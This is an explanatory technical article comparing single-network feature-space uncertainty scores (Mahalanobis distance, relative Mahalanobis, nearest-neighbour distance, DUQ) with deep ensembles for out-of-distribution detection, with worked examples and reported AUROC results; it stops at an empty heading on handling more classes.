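# Feature-space distance and density as uncertainty estimates in deterministic neural networks, compared with deep ensembles

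## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how do deep ensembles estimate it?

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning gives each of a neural network's predictions a number that indicates how much a user should trust it. Most networks in use are deterministic, meaning they have one fixed set of weights and always give the same output for the same input. They have no built-in way to indicate that an input is unlike their training data. One family of methods detects such inputs using the network's internal representation, by measuring how far a new input lies from the training examples or how densely the training examples surround it. These methods are usually compared with deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained from different random initial weights. Disagreement among the networks' predictions indicates uncertainty. An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and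 run as a single network, so a single network that estimated uncertainty equally well would be useful.

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor f passes an input x through many layers to produce a vector z = f(x), typically of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The space of these vectors is called feature space. A final layer then turns z into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive class probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples.

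### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from a training set in which every 7 is plain. If it is then given a 7 with a bar through its stem, the uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from a gap in the training data that a few hundred barred sevens would close. Other digits look halfway between a 4 and a 9, and even careful people disagree about how to label them. That uncertainty is aleatoric, and a million more labelled digits would not resolve it. A budget for labelling more digits is therefore better spent on barred sevens than on ambiguous digits.

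The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features. A handwritten digit that is illegible as a small grey image might be legible from a recording of the pen strokes. Aleatoric uncertainty is also defined only for inputs that the data source could have produced. A photograph of a shoe, for example, has no true distribution over the digits 0 to 9.

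### Why softmax entropy misses unfamiliar inputs

The uncertainty score that takes the least computation for a single network is softmax entropy, which measures the spread of its predicted probabilities: H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over the classes c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, the maximum is ln 2, about 0.693.

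Softmax entropy handles the ambiguous scrawl well because the standard training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. Mixed labels therefore push the output towards a mixed prediction. But the loss is a sum over training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the output for unfamiliar inputs, which depends on how the learned function extrapolates. The probabilities must also add up to one over the known classes, so the output can't represent "none of these".

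In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which introduced a density-based method called DDU, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on one-dimensional toy data with two labels. The labels overlapped around −4 and 4, and all five networks correctly gave high softmax entropy there. Between −2 and 2, where inputs were outside the training distribution, a network's entropy could be high, low or in between, and it differed from one network to the next. A user who had trained only one of the five could not have told which behaviour it had.

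### The ensemble recipe

If separately trained networks extrapolate differently, one can train several and look at the differences. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that most later work follows:

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Ordinary cross-entropy qualifies.
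2. Start M networks of the same architecture from different random weights, and train each on the whole training set in its own random order.
3. Average the M vectors of predicted probabilities.

They recommended an ensemble of five networks (M = 5). Adversarial training, an optional step, adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. On house-number images, its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Random starting weights and shuffled data made the networks differ enough. The more traditional method, training each network on a random resample of the data, made results worse in their tests. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

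Ensembles also improve accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. To see how ensembles handle unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on images of letters. As they added members, the entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose much faster than under Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of one network with random units switched off. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

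### Splitting the ensemble's entropy

The entropy of the averaged prediction, called predictive entropy, was the score in those tests. It has a flaw: it is high for a scrawl that every member finds ambiguous and also for an input on which confident members contradict one another. An identity separates the two cases. Writing p_m for the prediction of member m and p̄ for the average of all M,

H(p̄) = MI + (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

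The last term is the members' average entropy, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty. What remains, MI, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much one would expect to learn about which member is right from seeing the true label. Take four members and two classes:

| Outputs of the four members | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
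|---|---|---|---|
| All four 0.50/0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two 0.99/0.01, two 0.01/0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Two 0.60/0.40, two 0.40/0.60 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Predictive entropy is the same in every row because the average is always 0.50/0.50. In the first row, learning the label would give no evidence for one member over another, so mutual information is zero. In the second, it would nearly determine which pair is right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already used a closely related quantity to identify images on which their members disagreed. They summed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another, from each member to the average. Dividing that sum by M gives exactly the mutual information.

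The identity also gives a stronger reason to distrust the softmax entropy of a single network. The inputs in the first two rows have equal predictive entropy, so the contested input, which has more mutual information, must have the lower average member entropy. At least one member must therefore give it a lower softmax entropy than it gives the ambiguous input. Here all four do, so any one of these networks alone would rank the contested input as less uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues prove the general version for two inputs with similar predictive entropy. If the unfamiliar input has much higher predictive entropy, the proof no longer applies, and a single network may rank the pair correctly.

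Mutual information also has weaknesses. In the third row of the table, the members favour different classes, but the score barely changes because each member spreads its probability across the classes. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the standing criticisms of the measure.

A more basic doubt is whether disagreement adds much to the members' own uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, used the same kind of split, with variance in place of entropy for their main results. They built ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and three on ImageNet, then compared ordinary test images with shifted ones. Members disagreed more on the shifted images, as expected. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant.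 On these data, then, disagreement added almost no information about the shift beyond what the members' own uncertainty already gave. The shifted images were new or corrupted photographs of the same categories, though, so the result bears less directly on inputs from categories absent from the training data, which most comparisons between ensembles and feature-space methods use.

### Out-of-distribution detection and AUROC

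Most of those comparisons test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing inputs from a different distribution than the training data. For example, the experimenter trains a network on CIFAR-10, then computes an uncertainty score for CIFAR-10 test images and for images from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN. A good score is higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images.

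Anyone deploying the model would have to pick an uncertainty threshold above which to reject an input. Researchers avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. If two OOD images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be used to compare an entropy with a distance or a density, even though they have different units.

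AUROC depends heavily on the pair of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.944 for the softmax entropy of a single Wide-ResNet, a common image classifier, so softmax entropy appears to work fairly well there. They explain that curated benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy nearly always means an unfamiliar one. To test this, they built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with an equal number of synthetic ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD set. The softmax entropy of three different networks then reached only 0.83 to 0.84, because the scores for clothing and ambiguous digits overlapped. Evaluating on clean data alone can therefore overstate how well a score detects OOD inputs if the score mixes uncertainty from ambiguity with uncertainty from unfamiliarity,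 as an ensemble's predictive entropy does.

### Distance and density as stand-ins

Under one definition, epistemic uncertainty at a point should be high if the network has not been trained on that point, and should fall once the point is added to the training set and the network is retrained. Distance to the training data follows this pattern, because an unseen point is far from the data and becomes near once it is added. Density follows the opposite pattern, starting low and rising after the point is added. Both can therefore serve as proxies for epistemic uncertainty, using only a single network's features.

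The argument applies most clearly to distance to the nearest training example, which drops to zero when the point is added to the training set. It applies less well to methods that summarise each class by its mean, since adding one example to a class of 5,000 moves the mean only about a five-thousandth of the way towards that example. With these methods, most of any fall in the score has to come from retraining.

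Distance between raw pixels also passes this test, yet few people would trust it to tell a strange image from a familiar one, so passing the test is weak evidence. Mukhoti and colleagues state the further assumption that feature-space methods need, which is that inputs that differ in ways that matter have features that lie apart. A network can break this assumption by mapping unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse. Results on Dirty-MNIST show how much the assumption matters. The same density score, applied to the feature spaces of three networks, separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.71 in the small, early LeNet, 0.89 in the larger VGG-16, and 0.999 in a ResNet-18 trained with a constraint on how far its layers can stretch their inputs.

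Mukhoti and colleagues also checked whether density follows the amount of training data. They trained the constrained ResNet-18 on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaged each measure over the test set. Log density rose from −1,715 to −1,290 to −325, while the mutual information of a five-network ensemble fell from 0.457 to 0.225 to 0.048. Both changed in the expected direction. Softmax entropy showed no clear trend, going from 0.319 to 0.231 to 0.275. The reported correlation of 0.96 between negative log density and mutual information is weaker evidence, because it comes from three pairs of averages and each density was computed in the feature space of a separately trained network.

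### Where the claim of a lag comes from

In the background section of the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues wrote that no existing feature-space method was competitive with deep ensembles in uncertainty quantification, and they suggested feature collapse as a likely reason. They were referring to the methods that preceded DDU: Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from a class mean; DUQ and SNGP, which build distance into the network's output layer; and early density scores.

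Their introduction describes DUQ and SNGP more favorably, as "almost competitive" with ensembles on OOD benchmarks. Their measurements are consistent with both descriptions. On CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.937 and SNGP 0.940, compared with 0.977 for the predictive entropy of five networks. The gap is small on the AUROC scale, but neither method beat plain softmax entropy, which reached 0.944 on the same pair.

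The claim was thus an assessment of earlier work, made in 2021 to motivate a new method, DDU. The same paper's abstract reports that DDU performs as well as deep ensembles on several OOD benchmarks. Five years later, Gillis and Trappenberg give DUQ, DDU and a related method, DUE, their top rating for OOD detection, the same rating they give deep ensembles. The main evidence they cite for that rating is the DDU paper.

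## How do Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances score a new input?

Mahalanobis distance is the oldest of the methods that Mukhoti and colleagues judged to lag behind ensembles. It requires no change to training. The user takes a finished classifier, summarises the features of its training images, and measures how far a new input falls from that summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that later papers build on. Its basic score takes three steps:

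1. Pass every training image through the network, take its feature vector from the last layer before the output, and compute the mean μ_c of the vectors in each class c.
2. Subtract from each vector its own class mean, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. Σ records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), and keep the smallest.

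The Mahalanobis method amounts to Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), which fits one Gaussian per class, with the added assumption that all classes share the same covariance matrix. The log density under the nearest class's Gaussian is −½ times the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by linking them to the softmax. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with weights μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹, because the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels. They concluded that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian, but other feature distributions can produce softmax probabilities too. The cancelled term grows as z moves away from the data. The softmax doesn't include it, which is one way to explain why a softmax can give high confidence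 to a remote input whose Mahalanobis distance is large.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two features and two classes, with means (0, 0) and (10, 0) and shared covariance diag(4, 0.25), so features within a class have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean, (0, 0), is 9/4 = 2.25 for the point (−3, 0) and 2.25/0.25 = 9 for the point (0, 1.5). The first point is twice as far from that mean in Euclidean distance (3 versus 1.5), but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while the second is 3 standard deviations away. If the class is Gaussian, about 32% of its members have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the first point's, and about 1% have one at least as large as the second's.

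The same scaling gives misleading scores when unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in a direction in which the training features vary widely. The point (5, 0) is midway between the classes and resembles neither, but its squared distance is only 25/4 = 6.25, so it ranks as less unusual than (0, 1.5).

Σ is also hard to estimate well. With 512 features it has 131,328 distinct entries, and the training set may show almost no variation in some directions, in which case the formula divides by numbers close to zero. *Igeood* (2022), which compares its own detector with the Mahalanobis detector, notes that the matrix often lacks full rank and so has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to any direction in which the training features never varied, so an input that is unusual only in those directions gets an ordinary score.

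### The extra steps behind the 2018 results

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first is input perturbation, which moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction brings the features closer to the nearest class mean, then scores the altered image. This helps if familiar images move closer by more than unfamiliar ones do. The second is to compute means, covariances and distances at several layers of the network and take a weighted sum of the layers' distances. Early layers sometimes detected OOD images better than the last layer.

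They tested each combination on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD set. ODIN, the strongest earlier detector in the comparison, also perturbs the input, but its score is the largest softmax probability after dividing the logits by a constant.

| Score | AUROC | SVHN images rejected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32% |
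| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.939 | 55% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 0.983 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 96% |

The basic score beat the softmax but lost to ODIN. With either refinement, it beat ODIN too. However, Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both refinements using 1,000 images from each pair of training and OOD sets, so the detector meant to flag house numbers had already been tuned on images of them.

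Because users rarely have OOD images to tune on, Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with settings tuned on adversarial images, which are images like the training ones but altered to fool the network. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC against SVHN fell only from 0.981 to 0.976. But on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844 against SVHN and from 0.982 to 0.823 against LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Lee and colleagues wrote that their method, tuned this way, outperformed even ODIN tuned on real OOD images, but their table has exceptions. For example, ODIN reached 0.939 on the same ResNet against SVHN.

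Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested the full method on OOD sets that were not used for tuning. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC dropped from 0.979 to 0.688 on LSUN and from 0.974 to 0.719 on TinyImageNet, a set of reduced ImageNet photographs. For training on CIFAR-10, the drops were under 0.03. The near-perfect scores of 2018 therefore depended on the refinements and, for harder training sets, also on knowing the kind of OOD input in advance.

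The refinements also reduce the computational advantage over an ensemble. Perturbing the input requires a backward pass to find the direction and another forward pass to score the result, and the 2018 algorithm repeats this for each layer. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that these extra steps were needed because Lee and colleagues did not shape the feature space during training. Their own method, DDU, does so and fits a separate covariance for each class.

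### Which directions carry the signal

The assumption of a shared covariance is a poor description of real features. A softmax layer compares inputs by inner products, so the classes tend to spread out like spokes from a centre, each elongated in its own direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the score worked anyway. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions in which the features vary without correlation:

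squared distance = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Here l_d is the input's displacement from the class mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of the training features in that direction. A small displacement adds a lot to the distance when λ_d is small.

They then split the 512 directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the most variance, which explain about 70% of it, and the other 503. The distance over the nine separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.88, slightly worse than plain Euclidean distance at 0.89. The distance over the other 503 reached 0.94, as good as all 512 together. For classification the pattern was the reverse. A classifier using the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all of them, and one using the rest managed only 20.5%. (For that test they computed the directions without first subtracting class means, so the two splits are not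 identical.)

House numbers therefore differed from CIFAR-10 photographs mainly in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Class labels were almost unnecessary too, since a single Gaussian fitted to all the features, ignoring class, also gave 0.94. This undercuts the original justification, which derived the score from how a softmax separates classes. It also explains why the distance can add information to a softmax score, and Kamoi and Kobayashi improved detection by combining the distance with ODIN.

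### When the new classes resemble the old ones

House numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles, so researchers call them far-OOD for a network trained on such photographs. Inputs that share the style and general subject of the training data are near-OOD. For example, CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-100, because both sets contain small photographs of everyday things but their categories differ.

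Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the same decomposition to that pair and found the signal in the directions with the most variance instead. In the top 120, the CIFAR-10 images lay clearly farther out than the CIFAR-100 test images. In the rest, the two sets had about the same average distance. Those directions were still included in the sum, and their random variation obscured the difference, leaving an AUROC of 0.75.

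The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects this by subtracting a second distance. The method fits one Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training features regardless of class. The score is the smallest value of MD_c − MD₀ over the classes, where MD_c is the squared distance to class c and MD₀ is the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. In a direction where all the class means coincide, the spread around each class mean equals the spread around the overall mean, so the two contributions cancel. Only directions in which the class means differ contribute to the score. In the worked example, with equally large classes, μ₀ is (5, 0) and Σ₀ is diag(29, 0.25), because the gap between the classes adds 25 to the variance along the first axis.

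| Point | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0 | −0.86 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | −0.86 |
| (5, 0), midway | 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The midway point now ranks as the most unusual, as it should if new classes tend to fall between old ones. But (0, 1.5) scores the same as a class mean, because the subtraction has removed the second axis. Removing it helps when that axis holds only noise and hurts when unfamiliar inputs stand out there, as the house numbers did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's low-variance directions. The choice between the two distances therefore depends partly on which kind of unfamiliar input is expected.

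Ren and colleagues ran three near-OOD tests with networks trained from scratch, and the relative distance had a higher AUROC than the plain distance on all of them. It scored 0.810 against 0.749 for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, 0.897 against 0.885 with the roles swapped, and 0.690 against 0.531 on a benchmark of genetic sequences. The largest softmax probability, the simplest softmax score, reached 0.801, 0.893 and 0.665 on the same tests. The relative distance beat it by only 0.004 to 0.025, so most of the gain over the plain distance came from closing the plain distance's gap to softmax. On large pretrained networks that they fine-tuned, the relative distance did better in only three of six comparisons.

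On the genetic data, the plain distance also got worse with more training. Its AUROC fell from 0.66 after 50,000 steps to 0.53 after 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. A developer who chose the network with the best accuracy would therefore have picked one whose plain distances were close to useless. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

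The plain Mahalanobis score still struggled with near-OOD inputs in 2025. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for it with a ResNet-18 on four near-OOD tests from the OpenOOD benchmark. Adjusting the covariance raised the average to 0.80 and also improved the relative distance. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the relative distance also relies on statistical assumptions that often don't hold on other datasets, and that it weakens in high dimensions, where correlations between features are hard to estimate.

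### Keeping the training features: nearest neighbours

Both Mahalanobis scores compress the training set into means and covariances. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, kept the features themselves. They ran a standard normality test on each class and it rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject over departures too small to matter, so the detection results are the better evidence. Their method goes as follows:

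1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length one, and store the results.
2. Do the same to the features of the new input.
3. Find the Euclidean distance from the new vector to every stored one, and use the k-th smallest as the score.

The user still needs a threshold, which can be set using familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which applies the method, sorts the reference images' own k-th-neighbour distances and picks the threshold that gives a chosen error rate on those images. With 10,000 reference images and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

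Dividing feature vectors by their length made a large difference on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and the share of OOD images that were also accepted was 61 percentage points higher without the division. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Between vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it depends only on direction.

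The number k controls how much one odd training image can affect the score. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Epistemic uncertainty about an input should fall when similar training data is added, but a large k makes the distance score less responsive to such additions. When k is 50, adding the new point itself to the stored training data lowers its score only to what was the 49th-neighbour distance, not to zero.

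The score gives an estimate of density. If the k-th neighbour is at distance r, then k of the n stored points lie within r, so the density there is roughly proportional to k/(n·r^(m−1)) in an m-dimensional feature space. The exponent is m − 1 because the feature vectors have length one and so lie on the surface of a sphere. Ranking inputs from smallest to largest r is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest estimated density. Sun and colleagues used this to prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier computed from estimated densities, assuming that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where familiar ones are rare. Feature collapse breaks that assumption, and the features of real OOD images are unlikely to be spread evenly even without it.

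Their comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave these AUROCs:

| OOD set | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.913 | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.921 | 0.986 | 0.955 |
| Textures | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.950 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.938 | 0.736 | 0.968 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.886 | 0.696 | 0.899 |

Mahalanobis distance performed best on two sets but far worse than the softmax on two others. The nearest-neighbour score had a better average because it was never the worst of the three. A researcher who tested only on SVHN, the most common choice in this literature, would have picked Mahalanobis.

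ImageNet, with a thousand classes, was harder. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score averaged 0.555 over four OOD sets, barely above chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many classes and complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.844 and the softmax 0.820, but the softmax was ahead on every set except Textures, where the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.974 against 0.796.

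Changing the training loss helped more than changing the score. Sun and colleagues also trained networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of OOD images mistaken for in-distribution ones from 29% to 11% for nearest neighbours and from 38% to 17% for Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour average rose to 0.909.

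The nearest-neighbour score needs much more storage than the Mahalanobis score. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and this network produces 2,048 features for each, so storing them all takes roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis score's thousand means and one covariance matrix take about 25 megabytes. For the nearest-neighbour score, a random 1% of the images did nearly as well as the full set, with an average AUROC of 0.906 for the contrastive network. Scoring an image took 7.0 milliseconds with the 1% sample, the same as the plain softmax, and 10.5 milliseconds with the full set. The Mahalanobis score on the ordinary network took 35.8 milliseconds, about five times as long as the softmax and so comparable to running a five-member ensemble one network after another.

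### A recent hybrid, compared with an ensemble

These comparisons pit one single-network score against another, mostly on image classifiers that are small by present standards. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compared a descendant of both distances with ensembles, on a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They rescale the features by their covariance, as Mahalanobis distance does, and then compare the new input with individual stored training observations, as the nearest-neighbour score does. For rescaled features z and stored observations Z, the score is

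u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

where k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, K holds the similarities among the stored observations, and λ is a small constant. The score is near 1 far from all the stored observations and close to 0 at any one of them. Adding a single demonstration therefore brings its own score close to 0 at once, which neither a class mean nor a 50th neighbour achieves.

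Across ten simulated household tasks, the rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the paper's score and 0.75 for the best measure of disagreement between two separately trained models. With three random seeds, that difference is too small to rank one above the other. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the paper's score and 38.8 minutes with the disagreement measure.

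Keller and colleagues also tried a cruder score, the number of demonstrations each task had in the training data, which reached 0.82. Doing well on this test mostly required separating tasks with training data from tasks without any, and both their own score and the ensemble's could do that. Within a single task, neither score was much use for telling failures from successes. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the AUROC was 0.57 for their score and 0.55 for the ensemble's.

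## How can a network be trained to be less certain far from its data?

With an ordinary final layer, a network's prediction becomes more confident as an input moves away from the boundary between two classes, even where there are no training examples. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores leave the classifier and its predictions unchanged. DUQ and SNGP instead replace the final layer before training, so that the network's output depends on distance from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues judged both methods to perform worse than ensembles.

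### DUQ: a centroid for each class

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). DUQ is based on the radial basis function network, a 1990s design that gives each class a reference point, called a centroid, and assigns each input to the class with the nearest centroid. Researchers had mostly dropped the design because it was hard to train.

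For an input with features z, DUQ multiplies z by a matrix W_c, with a separate matrix for each class c, and compares the result with the centroid e_c, a list of n numbers:

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²), where d_c² = ‖W_c z − e_c‖² / n

The radial basis kernel K_c equals 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale σ. With σ = 0.5, K_c is about 0.135 at distance 1 and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at distance 3. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as the certainty score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values can all be close to zero, so DUQ can indicate that an input fits none of the classes.

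Each training step has four parts:

1. Treat each K_c as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, whether the input belongs to class c, and add up the binary cross-entropies: L = −Σ_c [y_c ln K_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − K_c)]. Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
2. Add a gradient penalty, λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)², which is smallest when the sum of the kernel values changes at a fixed rate as the input changes. It discourages feature collapse without ruling it out.
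3. Adjust the feature extractor and the matrices W_c by gradient descent on the total.
4. Move each centroid slightly towards the average of W_c z over the current batch's examples of class c.

The first and last parts address the old training problems. The kernel is almost flat far from a centroid, so a loss built directly on its value would give a badly placed example almost no gradient. But −ln K_c equals d_c²/2σ², which gets steeper with distance. The centroids used to be unstable, and the moving average makes them change more slowly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a momentum of 0.999, so the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each batch.

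### Why DUQ confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity

Suppose σ is 0.5, the centroids of classes A and B are two units apart, and, for simplicity, both classes use the same matrix W. The table shows four inputs on the line through the centroids.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | K_A | K_B | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical example of A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.923 | 0.002 | 0.923 |
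| Ambiguous, midway between A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Unfamiliar, beyond A | 1 | 3 | 0.135 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.135 |
| Unfamiliar, much farther out | 3 | 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

DUQ gives the ambiguous input, whose uncertainty is aleatoric, the same score as the unfamiliar input just beyond A, whose uncertainty is epistemic. The two kernel values together would distinguish these inputs here, but DUQ uses only the larger value as its score.

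Training reduces the problem somewhat. For an input that annotators label A half the time and B half the time, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. The midpoint between the centroids meets this condition if they are about 1.18 units apart, so ambiguous examples pull centroids together. But an unfamiliar input 0.59 units from either centroid would then score 0.5 too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ captures both kinds of uncertainty without a formal way to separate them.

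### DUQ against ensembles

In the DUQ paper's simplest test, the training data form two interlocking crescents in the plane. DUQ was certain only near the crescents. An ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and stayed certain far from any data, because its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary. Ensemble members that extrapolate in the same way don't disagree, so an ensemble isn't guaranteed to detect inputs far from its training data either.

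The image tests used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with MNIST digits as the OOD set, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN house numbers. The AUROCs were:

| Method | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

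DUQ clearly beat the ensemble on the clothing images. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's lead of 0.006 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, though ensembles of ten and fifteen networks reached 0.941 and 0.942. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that more complex data allow ensemble members to differ more while still fitting the training set. This would also explain why the ensemble did so poorly on the crescents.

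The gradient penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10. Without it, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, so a distance-based output layer is not enough by itself. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, compared with 95.2% for the ensemble. The best penalty strength, λ, also varied between datasets. The clothing result used λ = 0.05, and raising it to 0.5, the value for CIFAR-10, lowered the clothing AUROC to 0.932.

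Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ for CIFAR-10 by measuring how well the score separated right from wrong predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images. This requires no OOD images, whereas the tuning behind the best Mahalanobis results of 2018 did. For the clothing images, they chose λ using a third dataset, which contained images of letters.

The penalty also makes DUQ almost as slow to train as an ensemble of five networks. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 for DUQ without the penalty, 103 for DUQ with it, and 105 for the five networks. DUQ still saves time at prediction, where it takes only 25% longer than a single softmax network.

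### Trouble with more classes

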